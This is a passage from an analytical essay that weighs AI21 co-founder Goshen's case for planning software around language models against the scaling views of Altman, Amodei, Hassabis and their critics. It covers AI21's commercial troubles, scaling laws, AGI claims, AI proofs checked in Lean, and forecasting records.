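OpenAI's figures cannot show what caused the gains, because both its models and the software around them changed during 2026. Comparisons that hold one of the two fixed are more useful.

Better software helps even when the model stays the same. GPT-4o's gain on IFEval is one example. In another, researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, attempt tasks several times, compare summaries of the attempts and use those summaries to guide new attempts. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 46.9% to 59.1%.

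Better models also help without surrounding software. In the Google test, models working without tools scored anywhere from below 20% to 92.4% for consistency. Some of the largest gains come from letting a model write out its reasoning, as GPT-5 did in the multiplication tests. While reasoning, a model can split a problem into steps and check them, which is much of what Goshen wanted a separate planner to do. According to AiNews, AI21 argued when it launched Maestro that reasoning models were good at working through problems but struggled to use tools reliably and follow instructions strictly. Laboratories have since trained their models heavily on both skills.

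The two sources of improvement therefore overlap. Goshen was right that useful systems would combine models with tools, retrieval and checks. He was less right that a planning system, rather than the model, should be in control. In *Elevating long-horizon agentic tasks with orchestrated Test-Time Compute* (Dagan), AI21's product chief describes Maestro as separating decisions from the language model. Today's coding agents mostly leave the decisions to the model, as ReAct did in 2022. This is close to what Goshen called "prompt and pray", except that the model can now run tests and use error messages to correct its work.

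A control system separate from the model still makes sense where mistakes are expensive and the rules are clear. A bank can require a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, and ordinary code enforces that rule more reliably than a model does.

### What became of AI21

Maestro did not make AI21 a commercial success. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit* reported that in December 2025 the company was looking for a buyer at more than $2 billion, and that Goshen told employees by email it was in talks with several companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Some press totals for AI21's funding, such as $636 million, appear to include a $300 million round from 2025 that the company never completed, as CTech reported in January 2026.

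The talks with Nvidia failed, and by April AI21 was negotiating with the AI cloud company Nebius, according to CTech's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through*. Those talks also ended without a sale. On 18 May AI21 told employees it would cut its staff from about 180 to 70, CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reported. It also stopped selling language models on their own because it had concluded that those sales would not bring in enough to sustain the company, according to LatestLY.

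Nebius agreed to build Maestro into its cloud services. Sources told CTech that Nebius was also paying tens of millions of dollars for a team of AI21 employees, while AI21 insisted that it had signed a commercial partnership and had not sold the company.

In July Shashua told AI21 that he intended to leave the company and its board, Meir Orbach (2026) reported for the Israeli news site Ynet. Goshen and Shoham, the two remaining founders, spoke to Assaf Gilad (2026) of Globes in November, in an interview whose headline compares the crisis to going through the five stages of grief in an hour. By then AI21 had changed its business focus four times. The founders discussed their mistakes, what the newspaper called a healthy parting from Shashua, and a new product that Nvidia has embraced.

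This history is weak evidence about whether language models need a planning system around them. Globes blamed AI21's position largely on the cost of competing in AI. A small company that built its own models would have faced that cost whether or not Goshen was right about reliability. Maestro was also growing faster than AI21's other products when the search for a buyer began.

A correct idea can also fail to make money for the people who had it first. Larger companies can build planning and checks into their own products, and customers may then see no reason to buy them separately. Commercial success would have been poor evidence too, since companies sometimes pay for software that does little. AI21's troubles suggest that selling its own language models to cautious businesses was a bad bet. But Goshen's claim about reliability needs evidence from tests that compare the same model with and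 without the extra software, at the same cost.

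## How does his view compare with that of leaders who bet on scaling?

The best-known people betting on scaling are Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Both expect methods much like today's to produce AI that matches or beats human experts in most fields. Goshen's complaint that companies cannot depend on models alone does not contradict that forecast. But he expects reliability to come from the software around the model, while Altman and Amodei expect it to come mainly from better training.

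### The scaling law

The case for scaling began with measurements at OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and tested how well each predicted text it had not seen. Amodei was one of the authors. Their measure of prediction error, called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With plenty of data and training, loss depended on the number of parameters *N*:

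*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.38, which means the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 9%. For 10 billion parameters, the loss is 1.99 and the probability about 14%. Every tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 16%. More data and more computing power lowered it in a similar way, and some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The exact shape of the network made little difference. A laboratory could therefore estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

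The same law implies steeply diminishing returns. Loss is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Kaplan and colleagues also knew the trend had to end, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. Their equations began to contradict each other at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and they suggested that such models might have learned all they could from text by that point, though the estimate was very rough. Laboratories now train on trillions of tokens, and Amodei said in early 2026 that this stage of training was still bringing gains.

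Nobody has a settled explanation for the scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for it, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear.

A lower loss also does not show which abilities a model will gain, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have nothing to do with a given skill. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 10,000. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, it would go from almost always wrong to always right, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which technologies will appear next. For the same reason, the million-fold figure does not mean that halving a model's mistakes on a particular task takes a million times the computing power.

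Amodei now claims more for scaling laws than the 2020 paper did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that they "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities", and linked to that paper. But the paper predicts loss, with diminishing returns, and leaves open whether lower loss will improve performance on useful tasks. The evidence for Amodei's claim is that models have kept improving on almost every test of skill since 2020. This is good evidence, but relying on it means extrapolating a trend that the 2020 equations do not guarantee will continue.

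### What Altman and Amodei expect

Altman made the economic case for scaling in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He still thought the spending would be worthwhile, because the price of using AI at a given level was falling about tenfold a year and he expected each equal gain in intelligence to be worth far more to the economy than the last. The logarithm is only a rule of thumb, since Altman gave no unit for measuring intelligence.

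In the same essay, Altman loosely defined AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. A month earlier he had said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", according to Fortune (2025). He later told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close. A few days after that he took it back, saying he had meant it as a "spiritual" statement and that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. If he is right about the breakthroughs, more computing power alone will not be enough.

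In July 2026 Altman claimed that the AI singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). "Singularity" usually means a point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to predict. This was less of a change than it sounds, because he had already written in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started".

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" but also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Goshen had made much the same complaint about the word "agent" the year before. The complaint is fair here too, because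 nobody can test a claim that AGI has arrived unless the speaker defines AGI.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Early in 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of reaching it within ten years was 90% (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In June he wrote that one or two more years of the scaling trend would probably be enough.

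By September, Anthropic's CEO wanted the industry to slow down. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. So he still places that level in the future, but close enough that he wants to delay it.

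Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds a position in between. He said in December 2025 that laboratories must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

### What they mean by scaling

These leaders are all betting on more than larger language models. Altman's "resources" include the computing power a model uses while it works, which allows long written reasoning such as GPT-5 used to multiply numbers. In October 2026 he discussed how this computing power also makes large swarms of agents possible, according to the summary in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026).

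Amodei told Patel that he has believed the same thing since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, which include raw computing power, a large and varied body of data, long training, and an objective that stays useful however far training goes. Predicting text is one such objective. Another comes from reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success.

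Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the one for text prediction. Amodei replied that scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He also conceded that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words to learn and people do not, but guessed that it would not matter.

This view is compatible with using tools. Amodei's powerful AI has a keyboard, a mouse and internet access, and he allows that it might consist of several interacting models, so Goshen's calculator would fit in easily. Goshen's planning system would not fit, because Amodei's hypothesis is that a model learns planning and self-checking in training, and that clever methods such as a separate planner stop mattering.

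Altman seems less certain how much the surrounding software contributes. In April 2026 he said that when OpenAI's coding agent Codex does something amazing, he does not always know how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the harness, according to *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, an unofficial collection of his remarks.

### Other people who doubt scaling

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. He has long favored a different kind of deep learning, in which networks learn how the physical world behaves, for example from video. LeCun doubts that language models are a route to human-level intelligence, while Goshen doubts that deep learning alone is a sufficient basis for trustworthy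 products, and someone could accept either view and reject the other.

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Amodei cites the essay in support of his own hypothesis, and its argument is a serious objection to a system like MRKL, whose developers decide by hand which modules it needs. But Sutton thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

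Many researchers shared LeCun's view. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, over three quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield reported the result in March 2025. The wording does not make clear what counts as a current approach. A researcher who regarded reinforcement learning on long tasks as new could have agreed with the statement and still expected AGI within a few years.

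Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies. If so, a survey of academics will lean towards doubt about those techniques, and confidence inside the companies is weaker evidence than it looks. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, pointed out that the companies' big investments "have to pay off". Goshen's interest in Maestro is a similar reason to be suspicious of his view.

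### Shashua's change of view

Of AI21's founders, Shashua now sounds closest to the leaders of the AI labs. According to *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), a Globes interview from December 2, he spends most of his time on doubleAI, a start-up he founded three years ago with the computer scientist Shai Shalev-Shwartz. He was most impressed by Anthropic's Claude proving VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which calculations no efficient method can perform. He said no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude chose.

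Shashua called this an "AlphaGo Zero moment" for mathematics. AlphaGo Zero was a 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go and played moves that experts found alien. Shashua added that a few years ago an AI scientist would have found it hard to believe that AI could do the same in mathematics. That fits his own record, since he co-wrote the 2022 MRKL paper, which described some kinds of reasoning as beyond neural networks.

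Shoham said in April 2026 that a system that mixes correct answers with nonsense does not understand its subject. He was judging models by their worst answers, as Goshen usually does, while Shashua was judging them by their best. Both judgments can be true of the same model, so the three men disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Their clearest difference is that Shashua now credits AI with original reasoning, while Shoham doubts that it understands.

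Shashua has not simply adopted the leaders' methods either. He told Globes that the AI giants rely primarily on reinforcement learning, and contrasted doubleAI with them. But he agrees with them about the need for investment. At a conference in October, he said that innovation was no longer just a matter of brainwork and urged Israel to invest in AI infrastructure, according to Globes' *Shashua* (2026). He has a commercial interest here, because doubleAI has raised over $220 million and is selling its first product.

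His comparison with AlphaGo Zero also gives Goshen some support. The program paired a neural network with a conventional search that explored possible moves under the exact rules of Go, and the network played far worse without the search.

### What the results in mathematics show

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provided a fairly clean test of what a language model can do by itself. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access and kept to the contest's time limits. Google DeepMind's model also worked within the time limit, using ordinary language and exploring several possible solutions in parallel.

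A year earlier, Google DeepMind had scored 28 points with a system much closer to AI21's idea. It combined neural networks with the proof checker Lean. People first had to translate the problems into Lean's formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The language model that replaced it reasoned in words, scored higher and didn't need the problems translated, so a rule-following program turned out to be unnecessary, at least for contest mathematics.

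In autumn 2026 AI moved on to research problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November, both with versions for Lean. Globes also lists the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, among the problems solved that month. Language models and agents produced all of these results, which refute the idea that neural networks cannot do such reasoning.

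A Lean proof is a program in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small, well-tested checker verifies each step, so a model cannot hide a gap behind confident writing. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. If it doesn't, Lean will correctly certify a proof of something else, much as AI21's calculator returned exact answers to sums that the router had misread.

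The checker makes an inconsistent model useful. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. A success rate of about one in eleven is remarkable for open problems, but it would be too low for processing invoices. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

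Both camps can cite these results as support. Amodei can say that training produced the mathematical ability and that Lean only confirmed what the model had found. Goshen can say that a program with explicit rules lets people trust a long proof without reading every line, which is the division of labor he recommends. A Lean version cannot settle this by itself, because it shows that the proof is correct but not whether the model relied on the checker's error messages while searching for it.

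### Who forecast better?

The leaders have predicted the pace of AI progress better than most. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

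Individual forecasts fit this pattern. Altman wrote in June 2025 that systems that "can figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. Amodei had said AGI could come as early as 2026, but in September he still described the critical level as yet to be reached.

Todd's findings are evidence against predictions that progress would stall, though Goshen never published one. They are more relevant to his claim that unreliability keeps businesses from using AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Some of this money comes from consumers, but customers were clearly using imperfect models for a great deal of work.

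A good forecasting record does not show that scaling caused the progress. Someone who correctly predicted a score of 94% on FrontierMath could have expected it to come from larger models, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better tools, or all of these together.

### What would separate the two views

Mathematics and coding are a poor test of which view is right, because a program can check so much of the work. Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental doubt concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He is almost certain that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to them, and says this is already happening. Many of the jobs Goshen cares about, such as a bank's financial report, are at least partly hard to verify.

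Maestro still lacks an equal-cost comparison, which would be most revealing on a job like this if researchers repeated it with several generations of models and human experts graded the results. Suppose the first model makes serious errors in 10% of reports alone and 4% with the extra software. If a later model makes serious errors in 1% alone and 0.4% with the software, most of the improvement has come from training, but the software still removes the same share of errors, and a bank may well want it. If the later model's rate is 1% with or without the software, the model can do by itself what the software did, as Amodei's hypothesis implies. If the models' own error rate stopped falling at, say, 5%, however much computing power was added, that would be strong evidence for Goshen's statement that deep learning is necessary but not sufficient.

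This test would not settle LeCun's disagreement with Brockman, which is about AGI and could continue after almost any result. If a system of language models, reinforcement learning and tools did everything a human expert can, Brockman could say that text models had reached AGI, while LeCun could say that it took much more than scaling. To learn anything from the result, they would first have to agree on what counts as AGI and how much a laboratory may add to a language model before it stops being one.
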